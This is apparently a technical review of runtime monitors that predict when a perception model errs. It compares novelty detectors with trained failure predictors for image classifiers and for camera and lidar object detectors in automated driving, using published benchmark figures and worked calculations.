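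In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) found that the ranking of two detection methods reversed when the target changed from new classes to all errors, and they traced the reversal to errors on familiar classes. They selected 31,807 photographs from 637 classes outside the 1,000 that standard ImageNet networks learn. The photographs came from the same collection process as the familiar ones, so little differed apart from the class. They compared output confidence with Max-Logit, which uses the network's largest class score before conversion to probabilities. Averaged over 13 networks, Max-Logit was slightly better at separating new classes from familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.805 against 0.798. Output confidence was better at detecting errors across both groups, with an AUROC of 0.869 against 0.841.

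The two scores ranked the new-class images almost identically. Max-Logit detected novelty better because it accepted more of the familiar images that the network had mislabelled, which an error monitor should reject.

### Fitting a monitor only on correct outputs

The training data for a novelty detector usually include some images that the perception model gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues found that leaving those images out helps a little. Suppose a feature ranges from 2 to 5 for cats that the model classifies correctly, and one cat that it misclassifies has a value of 9. If the designers include that cat, Outside-the-Box extends its range to 9 and also accepts every value between 5 and 9.

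Refitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box without the mislabelled images raised its mean recall on errors from 0.75 to 0.77. Its precision fell by a small but statistically significant amount, and still rounded to 0.68. The gain in recall is small, but the change takes almost no extra work because the training labels already exist. The researchers tried it only on this monitor, which needs no alarm threshold, so the effect on the others is unknown.

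### How the split depends on the amount of shift

In the brightness test described earlier, the network labelled 93.7% of the original images correctly and 80.4% of those brightened by a factor of 2. At those rates, a mixture of 1,000 images of each kind would produce 63 errors on the originals and 196 on the brightened images. A perfect novelty detector would reject all of the brightened images and only the brightened images, so it would catch 196 of the 259 errors (76%) and discard 804 correct outputs.

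Now suppose only 100 of the 10,000 images are brightened. The network makes about 624 errors on the 9,900 originals and 20 on the brightened images. The same perfect detector catches only 3% of the errors, even though neither the network nor the detector has changed.

In general, let p be the share of inputs that are shifted, e_s the model's error rate on shifted inputs and e_f its error rate on familiar ones. For a perfect novelty detector,

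recall on errors = p·e_s / (p·e_s + (1 − p)·e_f)

precision on errors = e_s

The table applies these formulas to the network in the brightness test, with e_f = 6.3%. The last row assumes input from classes the network was never trained on, so every output is wrong.

| Shift | Precision | Recall, 50% shifted | Recall, 10% shifted | Recall, 1% shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness × 2 | 20% | 76% | 26% | 3% |
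| Brightness × 3 | 45% | 88% | 44% | 7% |
| Brightness × 4 | 62% | 91% | 52% | 9% |
| New classes | 100% | 94% | 64% | 14% |

Precision depends only on how severe the shift is, but recall also depends on how common the shift is. Guérin and colleagues' recall figures for new classes come from test sets with many new-class images. If new classes made up 1% of the input, a perfect novelty detector would miss 86% of this network's errors.

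The share of shifted input also depends on the period measured. Fog might account for 1% of a vehicle's frames over a year but nearly all frames during one foggy hour. In that hour, a perfect novelty detector would catch every error on foggy frames by rejecting all of those frames. If the perception model is wrong on 20% of foggy frames, 80% of those rejections are unnecessary.

### Replies in favour of novelty detection

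Novelty scores have also done poorly at finding errors in images larger and more varied than small photographs of frogs and ships, which are a poor guide to street scenes. Jaeger and colleagues included wildlife camera pictures and microscope images of tissue in their tests. They measured the error rate among the images that a monitor accepted, averaged over all possible thresholds. On familiar wildlife pictures, this rate was 8.6% for output confidence and 18.8% for the Mahalanobis distance, using the same type of network. The Mahalanobis distance did better in some tests with new classes. When they held back some of the SVHN digits during training, for example, its error rate was 12.4%, against 14.7% for output confidence.

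Novelty detection also catches a larger share of errors as the perception model improves. When the unfamiliar inputs are new classes, a perfect novelty detector misses only the mistakes on familiar input. More training on the same classes can reduce those mistakes, but not the errors on new classes. One network in Jaeger and colleagues' study labelled 98.76% of the CIFAR10 test images correctly. With that accuracy on familiar input, and new classes making up 1% of all inputs, a perfect novelty detector would catch 45% of the errors instead of 14%.

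Some shifts are also severe enough to justify rejecting every input. At a brightness factor of 4, the network is wrong on 62% of the images, and it may be hard to pick out the ones it gets right. *TrustLoRA* (2025) found that covariate shift makes a classifier's wrong outputs much harder to separate from its correct ones. If a failure predictor cannot separate them in thick fog, raising an alarm whenever there is thick fog may be safer. It is therefore important to test how accurate trained failure predictors remain under shift.

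*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) supports a compromise between detecting distribution shift and predicting failures. It proves that when some inputs may be out-of-distribution, the best strategy for rejecting inputs has to balance spotting misclassified inputs with telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Most novelty detectors output a single score, but the paper got better results by combining the scores of two existing methods.

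### What driving data show

To apply the formulas to a vehicle, engineers need its detector's error rates on familiar and unfamiliar frames, and few driving studies report both. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) marks a frame as wrong if the detector missed any object in it, but does not report results separately for familiar and shifted frames. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) scores accuracy under disturbances separately from the detection of unknown objects, but it covers networks that label pixels, not object detectors. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg, 2024) compares familiar data with several kinds of shift and reports that accuracy can fall below 80% in heavy rain. However, its networks receive images already cropped around a single object, so they cannot miss an object.

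The closest match is *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* by Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026). They trained five object detectors only on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset. They tested the detectors on other clear daytime images from BDD100K and on fog, rain, snow and night images from another dataset, ACDC. The table shows the share of cars and pedestrians missed by YOLO11m, the detector that scored highest in clear conditions.

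| Condition | Cars missed | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day (familiar) | 24% | 45% |
| Fog | 24% | 55% |
| Snow | 23% | 53% |
| Rain | 26% | 58% |
| Night | 40% | 64% |

The detector missed about the same share of cars in fog and snow as on clear days, so identifying foggy frames would not help a monitor predict missed cars. Pedestrians were harder to detect in every adverse condition, but the detector missed 45% of them even in clear daylight. If one pedestrian in ten appeared at night and the rest on clear days, a monitor that perfectly identified night frames would catch 14% of the missed pedestrians. Rejecting a tenth of the pedestrians at random would catch 10%.

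Detection of other objects worsened much more at night. For buses, the five detectors lost 77% to 88% of their average precision, a score that combines missed objects and false detections. The night images contained only 57 buses, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a novelty alarm could be far more useful for some objects than for others.

These rates are per object, and they would be different for a monitor that accepts or rejects whole frames. The clear test images contain about 11 cars each, and the adverse images about 4. Based on Mahin and colleagues' figures, YOLO11m missed an average of 3.2 cars and pedestrians per clear image and 1.9 per adverse image. If one missed object makes a frame wrong, the familiar, clear frames may have been wrong more often than the unfamiliar, adverse ones, simply because the streets were busier.

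The comparison has other weaknesses. The clear and adverse images come from different datasets, so the cameras and streets probably differ as well as the weather. Many of the missed pedestrians may have been too far away to be in danger. The 47% share of adverse images in the combined test set is not an estimate of how often a particular vehicle meets such conditions.

An operator could measure how often unfamiliar input and wrong output occur without each other in its own vehicles by labelling a random sample of frames from normal driving. The sample would have to be large. If 1% of frames are unfamiliar, 10,000 labelled frames would include only about 100 unfamiliar ones.

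## How does a monitor learn to predict that a detector has missed something?

An object detector draws no box for an object it misses, so a failure predictor has to learn which indirect signs tend to accompany misses.

### The training recipe

Most recent failure predictors for object detectors follow much the same steps, which Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, set out as a general framework:

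1. Train the detector on one part of a labelled driving dataset, then freeze it so that its adjustable numbers no longer change.
2. Run the frozen detector on a part of the dataset that it was not trained on.
3. Compare its boxes with the true ones and mark each frame "error" or "no error".
4. Record signals from each frame, such as the activations, which are the values that the detector's layers compute.
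5. Train a small classifier to predict the mark from the signals.
6. Choose the score that triggers an alarm, and test the monitor on frames that neither network has seen.

This method needs separate labelled data for the detector, the monitor and the final test. Yatbaz and colleagues used 60% of the frames to train the detector, 20% to train the monitor and 20% for the final test. KITTI, a dataset recorded in Karlsruhe, has 7,481 labelled images, so the monitor learned from only about 1,500 of them.

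Some early monitors learned from failures on the detector's own training frames, including an evaluator for human pose estimation that Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) describe in *Run-time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*. This saves data but provides few failures, because training pushes the detector to get those frames right. One of Guérin and colleagues' image classifiers, for example, got only 0.25% of its training images wrong. The successes are also misleading, because the detector may have memorised them. If it has memorised a frame in which a van half hides a pedestrian, the monitor learns that such scenes are safe and will raise no alarm if the detector misses a similar pedestrian on the road.

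Errors are usually the minority even on new frames. In the data used to train *TRIM*, 3,040 of 22,507 frames contain an error, so a classifier that always answered "no error" would be right 86% of the time. One remedy is to give each error frame more weight. Keser and Knoll use the ratio of correct frames to error frames, which would be 6.4 for those data. Another is focal loss, which reduces the penalty on frames that the classifier already gets right with confidence:

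loss = −(1 − q)^γ · log q

Here q is the probability that the classifier gives the right answer. With γ = 5, the factor in front of the logarithm is 0.03 for a frame at q = 0.5 and 0.00001 for a frame at q = 0.9, so training concentrates on hard frames.

The same alarm threshold can give different recall each time a monitor is trained. *TRIM* trained its best monitor from three random starting points and used a threshold of 0.5 each time. The monitor caught 66% of errors on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A team that needs a particular recall therefore has to set the threshold for each trained monitor, using labelled frames that it keeps out of the final test.

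### What counts as an error

The monitor learns to predict whatever the marks in step 3 represent. In *Per Frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection*, Rahman (2021) trained a monitor to predict when a frame's mean average precision (mAP) falls below a critical level. mAP is the average precision for each object class, averaged over the classes. Related monitors estimate mAP over a stretch of driving. In their work on camera images, Yatbaz and colleagues marked a frame as an error if its mAP was below 0.5.

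This label can hide dangerous misses. Suppose a frame contains ten vehicles and one pedestrian, and the detector makes no false detections. Average precision for a class is then the share of its objects that the detector finds. If it finds the pedestrian and eight vehicles, mAP is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9 and the frame counts as correct, even if one of the missed vehicles is directly ahead. If it finds nine vehicles but misses a distant pedestrian, mAP is (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45 and the frame counts as an error. Yatbaz and colleagues show a KITTI frame labelled "no error" in which the detector missed a cyclist whom the car might have hit.

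The level chosen for mAP also changes how good the monitor appears. Yatbaz and colleagues retrained one monitor at four levels, with the same detector, YOLOv8, and the same datasets:

| A frame is an error if mAP is below | AUROC on KITTI | AUROC on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Higher levels may bring in subtler errors, such as missed distant objects, which are harder to predict and may not matter for safety. One monitor's AUROC of 0.95 and another's of 0.84 may therefore differ only because the labels do.

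For lidar, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, switched to a stricter rule, under which a frame is an error if the detector misses any object at all. No miss can then disappear in an average, but the label now depends heavily on how busy the street is. If a detector misses each object with probability m, independently of the others, the chance that a frame with n objects is an error is

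1 − (1 − m)^n

If a detector has a 5% chance of missing each object, independently of the others, its chance of missing at least one is 5% in an image with one object, 40% with ten and 79% with thirty. A monitor could therefore score well by telling busy streets from empty ones, without any information about which objects the detector tends to miss.

Restricting the label to the area near the vehicle reduces this problem and leaves out distant objects. *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) counted only misses inside an ellipse extending 30 metres ahead of the vehicle, 20 metres behind it and 10 metres to each side. Almost every frame had just one or two objects in that area.

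On nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore with labels all around the vehicle, a monitor that read the detector's last layer had an AUROC of 0.89 when any miss counted and 0.77 when only misses in the ellipse counted. The drop would be expected if the monitor that scored 0.89 had partly been recognising busy streets. But on KITTI, where people labelled only the objects in front of the car, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.80 to 0.83, so busyness can't be the whole explanation.

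The researchers also tried deleting all lidar points outside the ellipse before running the monitor. This raised the AUROC to 0.81 on nuScenes but lowered it to 0.74 on KITTI. Deleting points removes irrelevant data, but it also cuts through objects at the edge of the ellipse.

### From raw images to the detector's layers

*Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) describes an early monitor of this kind, which flew on a drone in dense forest. The drone used a single forward camera to estimate the distance to trees, and its planner used those estimates to judge which of 78 possible five-metre paths would end in a collision. During the flights that collected training data, a pair of stereo cameras mapped the same trees, and the researchers treated the stereo map as the truth. The monitor learned to predict, for each image, the share of paths that the single-camera system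 had judged correctly. The researchers could calculate that share from the stereo map, so nobody had to label images by hand.

The monitor read the raw image and the optical flow, which is the apparent motion of each pixel between frames. A neural network extracted features from both, and a simpler model turned these into a failure score between 0 and 1. The researchers kept whole sequences together when they split the 60,000 images into training and test sets. A random split would have put almost identical neighbouring frames in both sets and made the test too easy.

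When the score passed 0.5, the drone stopped following its planned path and moved in a straight line without turning, for three seconds at a time, until its view improved. With the monitor, the drone flew about 1,000 metres on average without crashing, clearly further than it did without the monitor. The monitor also identified unreliable images better than the perception system's own uncertainty estimate did.

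Daftry and colleagues wanted to catch familiar but difficult images as well as unfamiliar ones, and both kinds set off alarms in flight. Some alarms came from overexposed images and sudden turns, which are ordinary problems for a drone's camera. Others came when the drone reached open ground, which it had not seen before. The flights had no ground truth, so it is unclear how many of the alarms were correct.

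A monitor that scores the whole image can't show where the missed object is. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) locates possible misses by finding inconsistencies in the detector's output. If the detector boxed a car in earlier frames, a tracker estimates where the car should be now, and a missing box there is a candidate miss. So is a car that the detector boxes in only one of two stereo images. A classifier then uses simple features, such as the candidate's size and its overlap with other boxes, to decide whether the miss is real.

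Although the researchers trained this classifier only on images from a video game, it reached an average precision of 0.94 on KITTI when it used the tracker and the most accurate of three detectors. Treating every candidate as a real miss gave 0.87. But both figures cover only the candidates. A car that the detector never boxed, in any frame or from either camera, produces no disagreement and so never becomes one.

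Monitors that read activations could in principle catch such a car, because the detector's early layers may respond to it even if the final layer produces no box. Each layer contains many channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers that shows how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the scene. In their camera study, Yatbaz and colleagues compared several ways to read the last of these layers. With a detector called FCOS on BDD100K, a monitor that used the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel had an AUROC of 0.84 and failed to flag 20% of error frames. Feeding the full grids to a second network gave an AUROC of 0.78 and left 24% of error frames unflagged. Setting the weakest three quarters of the activations to zero first, a technique borrowed from novelty detection, raised the AUROC to 0.81 and reduced the unflagged share to 11%.

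Lidar data are mostly empty space, and in the lidar detectors that Yatbaz and colleagues studied, far fewer than 1% of the last layer's activations were above zero. The researchers suspected that earlier layers would hold more useful information. On nuScenes, a monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 when it used the processed point cloud, before the main layers, 0.93 when it used a middle layer, and 0.89 when it used the last. On KITTI, the figures were 0.84, 0.84 and 0.80. The processed point cloud has larger grids, so the monitor took about 54 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor, compared with 5 milliseconds for the last layer.

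### Weighing several layers at once

Layer Feature Attention (LFA), the method that Keser and Knoll developed for camera detectors, reads four layers and learns how much weight to give each. It first averages each channel over the whole image, which leaves 256 numbers for the earliest layer and 2,048 for the last. A learned conversion turns each layer's list into a vector of the same length. An additional learned vector, the classification token, then gathers information from the layers using attention weights:

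α = softmax(q·Kᵀ / √d)

The token supplies the query q, and the layers and the token itself supply the keys, which are the rows of K. The better a layer's key matches the query, the larger its weight. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in q, keeps the scores from growing with d, and the softmax function makes the weights positive and sum to 1. The token adds up the information from the layers in proportion to these weights, and a small network uses the result to predict "error" or "no error".

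Keser and Knoll tested LFA on two detectors, DETR and Faster R-CNN, and counted a frame as an error if the detector missed any object at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The table compares LFA with a monitor that uses only the last layer. "Errors accepted" is the share of error frames that the monitor did not flag.

| Dataset and detector | LFA: AUROC | LFA: errors accepted | Last layer: AUROC | Last layer: errors accepted |
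|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.91 | 21% | 0.89 | 6% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.84 | 20% | 0.79 | 20% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.80 | 13% | 0.77 | 33% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.72 | 3% | 0.70 | 4% |

LFA has the higher AUROC in every row, but with DETR on KITTI it let through more than three times as many errors. Keser and Knoll attribute this to the small number of error frames there. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so a monitor can rank frames better overall and still do worse at the threshold its designers used.

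The 3% in the last row is less impressive than it looks. A ROC curve plots a monitor's recall against its false-alarm rate as the threshold changes, and AUROC is the area under it. If the curve bends only one way, as it usually does approximately, it lies above the two straight lines that join its ends to the operating point, with false-alarm rate f and recall r. The area under those lines is (1 + r − f)/2, so

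f ≥ 1 + r − 2 × AUROC

With r = 0.97 and an AUROC of 0.72, f is at least 0.53, so this monitor probably rejected more than half of the correct frames to catch 97% of the errors.

Attention accounts for only part of LFA's advantage. On KITTI with Faster R-CNN, the last layer alone produced an AUROC of 0.79, all four layers weighted equally produced 0.82, and the full method produced 0.84. Attention also reduced the share of errors accepted from 28% to 20%. The learned weights were highest for the second layer on KITTI (0.50) and the third layer on BDD100K (0.67). Keser and Knoll suggest that BDD100K's varied weather and lighting make fine visual detail less reliable, so the monitor benefits from more abstract features.

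### When the labels themselves are wrong

Some of LFA's apparent false alarms came from frames with incomplete annotations. In one KITTI frame, the detector had boxed distant vehicles that the annotators had left out, and in another it had found an unlabelled bicycle. Keser and Knoll take these alarms as a sign that LFA can reveal gaps in perception. That seems generous, because the detector had found these objects. The alarms were wrong unless the detector had also missed something else that the annotators had overlooked.

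An unlabelled object does more harm when the detector misses it too, because the frame then counts as correct. The monitor learns from such frames to accept real errors, and in the final test, justified alarms on them count as false. Suppose 15 frames in 100 contain a miss, and in 3 of them the annotators overlooked the same object as the detector. A perfect monitor would raise 15 alarms, but 3 would be scored as false, so its measured precision would be 80%.

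When frames are labelled by mAP, missing annotations can also cause the opposite mistake. A correct box around an unannotated car counts as a false detection, which can lower mAP enough for a good frame to be labelled an error. Yatbaz and colleagues warn that incomplete annotations may confuse a monitor because the activations can indicate an object where the annotations show none.

### Reading successive lidar frames

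The activation-based monitors described so far judge each frame separately. *TRIM* tests whether a short history helps, since a detector may lose an object gradually as another vehicle blocks the view. It monitors CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, on nuScenes, where people labelled two frames per second.

Its label covers only the road ahead, in a corridor 50 metres long that extends 5.5 metres to each side of the vehicle's centre line. A frame is an error if any road user in the corridor has no detected box of the same class centred within 3 metres of it. This test is lenient because it accepts a box almost 3 metres from a car's true position, and any confidence score above 0.1 is enough. A planner that ignored low-confidence boxes would face more misses than the label records.

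For each channel, the monitor computes five statistics over the whole grid: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version uses an early block of layers with 128 channels and a middle block with 256, which gives 384 × 5 = 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network then finds patterns across the current frame and the previous three, a span of 1.5 seconds. The network runs in 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to extract the statistics.

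The table compares it with a single-frame version, a nearest-neighbour score and the detector's own confidence. The nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to the 50 most similar training frames. It is close to a novelty score, but it uses only training frames that the detector got right.

| Monitor | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's confidence | 0.436 | 96% |
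| Nearest neighbour | 0.617 | 87% |
| Trained on single frames | 0.686 | 82% |
| Trained on four frames | 0.704 | 76% |

Training on labelled errors helped more than adding earlier frames. The single-frame and four-frame versions were compared on the same test scenes and averaged over three training runs, so the difference of 0.018 is probably real for these scenes. It may not hold for others, because the comparison covered only one detector and one dataset. Most of the benefit came from the first additional frame. In a version that also used a later layer, the AUROC rose from 0.679 with one frame to 0.694 with two, and reached only 0.697 with eight.

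The training data may have limited the monitor's performance. Its 700 training and validation scenes match the standard nuScenes training set, on which developers normally train CenterPoint. If the frozen detector was trained on that set, the monitor learned from frames already used to train the detector. The effect may be small, since the detector made errors in 14% of those frames and 15% of the test frames.

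An AUROC of 0.70 is also well below the 0.93 that Yatbaz and colleagues reported for the same type of detector on the same dataset, but their monitor used full activation grids and their label included misses in every direction. When they used summary statistics from the last layer instead of full grids, the AUROC was 0.73.

### What 95% recall costs

The test set for *TRIM* has 6,019 frames, of which 918 contain an error and 5,101 do not. At 95% recall, the four-frame monitor catches about 872 errors and misses 46. It also rejects 75.9% of the correct frames, or about 3,870 false alarms. The table repeats the calculation for lower recalls.

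| Recall | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 459 | 1,219 | 27% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 734 | 2,561 | 22% | 0.43 |
| 90% | 826 | 3,275 | 20% | 0.54 |
| 95% | 872 | 3,872 | 18% | 0.64 |

At 95% recall, the monitor raises an alarm on 79% of all frames, and 18% of its alarms are correct, compared with 15% for random alarms. The version that uses history raises about 300 fewer false alarms than the single-frame version. The paper recommends combining the monitor, as a lightweight signal, with other evidence rather than relying on it alone for safety.

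The figures may also slightly overstate the monitor's performance because the researchers chose the threshold for each recall level using the test frames themselves. A vehicle would need a threshold chosen in advance, and the monitor's recall on new roads could be higher or lower than 95%.

### Predicting misses before they happen

The researchers also trained monitors to predict whether a later frame would contain an error. The version that used all three sets of layers had an AUROC of 0.692 for the current frame, 0.697 for half a second ahead, 0.687 for 1.5 seconds and 0.668 for 2.5 seconds. A reliable warning 1.5 seconds ahead would be valuable, because a car at 50 km/h covers about 21 metres in that time.

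These results do not yet show that the monitor gives such a warning. If the detector has been missing a parked car for a second, it will probably still miss it half a second later, and the monitor can predict the later error by recognising the current one. The label doesn't identify which object the detector missed, so the test can't separate continuing misses from new ones. A better test would include only frames in which the detector currently finds every object, and measure whether the monitor can predict which of them will soon be followed by a miss.

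### Why confidence did worse than chance

The confidence monitor in *TRIM* used the highest score among the detector's boxes and treated a low value as a warning. Its AUROC was 0.436, meaning that the highest score tended to be lower on correct frames than on frames with errors. *TRIM* suggests that this is because frames with errors tend to contain more objects. With ten cars in view, at least one is likely to be close and clearly visible, so the highest score is high, but the detector also has more chances to miss something. On a nearly empty road, the only box may be a distant car with a modest score, and the detector may have missed nothing.

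Reversing the rule, so that high confidence triggers the alarm, would raise the AUROC to 0.564. The reversed monitor would in effect be a crude detector of busy streets. The trained monitors may also rely on how busy the street is, since channel statistics probably change with the number of objects too. Comparing them with a count of the detector's boxes would show how much more they have learned, but the paper's baselines do not include such a count.

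Confidence can still be useful to a trained monitor. Keser and Knoll trained a classifier to predict misses from the detector's confidence scores. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.85. With DETR on BDD100K it was 0.80, slightly better than the monitor that used the last layer.

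## Do failure predictors beat novelty detectors, and do they hold up in unfamiliar conditions?

The trained monitor beat the nearest-neighbour score by a moderate margin in *TRIM*'s lidar tests. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (KGFP) reports a much larger gap on camera images, and also tests both kinds of monitor on images unlike the training data.

### Comparing two descriptions of an image

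KGFP monitors YOLOv8, a widely used camera detector, only for missed people. An image counts as unsafe if YOLOv8 misses at least one person at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and safe otherwise.

The monitor compares two descriptions of each image. One comes from YOLOv8's inner layers, at three scales suited to small, medium and large objects. The other comes from DINO, a vision foundation model that learned general visual features without labels. The comparison has four steps:

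1. The monitor merges the three scales of detector features and uses attention to mix in information from DINO's description.
2. One small network converts the merged features into a vector a of 64 numbers, and another converts DINO's description into a vector b of the same length.
3. The monitor computes the cosine of the angle between them, s = a·b / (|a| |b|), which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
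4. It accepts the image if s is above a threshold, which was 0.843 in the main experiment.

Training adjusts the monitor so that the vectors align for safe images and diverge for unsafe ones, while YOLOv8 and DINO stay frozen.

The designers chose to measure an angle so that strange input would raise an alarm by default. Two random vectors with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. With 64 dimensions, their cosine averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√64 = 0.125, so a cosine of 0.843 is almost seven standard deviations above average. The monitor would therefore reject nearly any input that produced random vectors. But an unfamiliar image may produce vectors that are far from random, so the design doesn't guarantee an alarm.

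### Results on familiar photographs

The researchers trained the monitor on about 58,000 photographs of people from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and tested it on 2,693 others. They mainly measured what share of the people in the images the monitor accepted were found by YOLOv8. They set the threshold to reject 5% of safe images.

Without a monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people. In the images that KGFP accepted, it found 84.5%. The rate was higher because KGFP had rejected many of the images in which YOLOv8 missed someone, not because the detector itself had improved.

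Three novelty detectors that use YOLOv8's features barely helped, with figures between 65.1% and 65.5%. Their AUROC for separating unsafe images from safe ones was at most 0.543, compared with 0.929 for KGFP.

The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so a perfect novelty detector would have accepted all of them. The near-chance scores confirm that there is little novelty to detect when a perception system misses people in familiar scenes, but they do not show that the detectors are bad at detecting novelty.

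The monitors' training was also unequal, because the researchers trained KGFP on labelled misses but fitted the novelty detectors only on safe images. The table separates the effect of labels from the effect of each monitor's inputs. ViM, a novelty score, measures how much of an image's features lie outside the main directions of variation in the training data.

| Monitor | Learns from labelled misses | Reads | People found in accepted images |
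|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% |
| ViM | No | YOLOv8's features | 65.5% |
| DINO-ViM | No | DINO's features | 65.2% |
| DINO-MLP | Yes | DINO's features | 69.1% |
| KGFP with an ordinary classifier in place of the angle | Yes | Both | 83.7% |
| KGFP | Yes | Both | 84.5% |

DINO-MLP, a group of small networks trained with the same labels as KGFP, is a fairer comparison than the novelty detectors, and KGFP still beats it by 15.4 percentage points. Adding labels alone improved a monitor that used only DINO's features by about 4 points. Most of the remaining gain came from combining labels with features from the object detector, YOLOv8, and the angle contributed less than 1 point. The tables don't include a classifier trained on YOLOv8's features alone, so it is unclear how much DINO adds.

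KGFP may also have partly learned to recognise crowds. The test photographs contain four people on average, and one miss makes an image unsafe. A monitor that rejected every crowded photograph would probably raise the share of people found, because small and half-hidden people are common in crowds. The researchers also set the threshold on photographs that YOLOv8 had trained on, so the false-alarm rate on the test images may have been above or below 5%.

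### Results on sketches, tattoos and bad weather

The researchers then ran the same monitors, with the same thresholds, on six image collections that look different from ordinary photographs. The table shows what share of the people in accepted images YOLOv8 found. The nearest-neighbour score uses the distance to the fifth-closest training image in YOLOv8's feature space.

| Images | No monitor | Nearest neighbour | ViM | DINO-MLP | KGFP |
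|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 14.3% | 14.9% | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 32.7% | 34.1% | 26.3% | 29.5% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 33.4% | 36.2% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 38.5% | 34.5% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 10.1% | 11.2% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 68.3% | 67.3% | 65.2% | 71.4% |
| Average | 29.1% | 32.8% | 32.4% | 30.0% | 34.2% |

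KGFP has the highest average, but it leads the best novelty detector by only 1.4 points, compared with 19 points on familiar photographs. Novelty detectors did better on sketches and handmade objects. The paper's conclusion reports 85% for both familiar data and novel domains, but its table shows no more than 71.4% on any shifted collection.

KGFP's lead of 1.4 points also depends on which foundation model it uses. When the researchers replaced DINO with CLIP, KGFP's average fell to 32.6%, slightly below the nearest-neighbour score. With SigLIP, it rose to 35.2%.

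DINO-MLP did worse than both novelty detectors on average, even though it learned from labelled misses. In rain, snow and fog, and on tattoos, YOLOv8 found a smaller share of the people in the images DINO-MLP accepted than in the full set of images. Training on failures therefore doesn't ensure that a monitor will be useful under shift.

KGFP looks better on measures that don't depend on a single threshold. Its average AUROC on the shifted collections was 0.803, against 0.689 for the nearest-neighbour score. Averaged over all false-alarm rates, YOLOv8 found 55.8% of people in the images that KGFP accepted, and 47.5% in those that the nearest-neighbour score accepted. So KGFP still ranked shifted images fairly well by risk, but the threshold set on familiar photographs was probably wrong for them. The comparison at fixed thresholds is also weak because one monitor may have rejected far more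 images than another to reach a similar figure.

The weather images are the most relevant to driving. On these, KGFP reduced the share of people missed from 33.9% to 28.6%, a relative reduction of 16%. The nearest-neighbour score achieved a 6% reduction, while KGFP achieved 57% on familiar photographs. However, none of these collections consists of driving footage, and a vehicle would have to run DINO alongside its detector, which the researchers say adds significant computation.

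### Plain confidence against learned scores

Learned failure predictors did less well in earlier work on classifiers. Jaeger and colleagues used the FD-Shifts benchmark to compare 13 scores from separate research fields, whose methods researchers had rarely compared with each other. The scores included novelty scores, several measures of uncertainty, and ConfidNet, a network that learns to predict how much probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. A low prediction signals a possible error.

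The researchers trained classifiers on six image collections, including wildlife photographs, tissue samples and small everyday photographs. They tested the scores on familiar images, new varieties of known classes, images corrupted in 15 ways at five strengths, and new classes.

Their metric, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), is the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds. Suppose the score ranks a classifier's labels for four images from most to least trustworthy, and only the third label is wrong. Accepting the top one, two, three or four images gives error rates of 0%, 0%, 33% and 25%, so the AURC is about 15%. If the score had ranked the wrong label last, the AURC would have been about 6%. A more accurate classifier also lowers the AURC, because it makes fewer errors.

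No method beat softmax confidence, the confidence from the classifier's output, across the whole range of tests. The table shows some of the results for convolutional networks, the older of the two types of classifier in the study. Max-Logit represents the novelty scores.

| Test | Softmax confidence | ConfidNet | Max-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, familiar | 6.2% | 14.3% | 9.0% |
| Wildlife, shifted | 7.0% | 14.4% | 8.8% |
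| Tissue samples, familiar | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Tissue samples, shifted | 14.3% | 13.2% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR10, familiar | 0.56% | 0.53% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR10, corrupted | 9.3% | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| CIFAR100, new classes from another collection | 32.1% | 28.5% | 27.0% |

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that ConfidNet fails to generalise to harder datasets and to covariate shift. The wildlife results support the claim about harder datasets, since ConfidNet's error rate was about twice that of softmax confidence. The evidence on covariate shift is more mixed. ConfidNet was slightly better than softmax confidence on corrupted CIFAR10 images and on shifted tissue samples, but averaging softmax confidence over several randomised runs of the network did better still on the CIFAR10 images.

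Novelty scores led mainly on new classes that looked very different from the familiar ones. These tests left out familiar images that the classifier had mislabelled, which removed the errors that novelty scores tend to miss. Novelty scores did worse than confidence on most covariate shifts. For example, with a newer type of classifier, the Mahalanobis distance had an AURC of 15.9% on new varieties of known classes, compared with 10.5% for softmax confidence.

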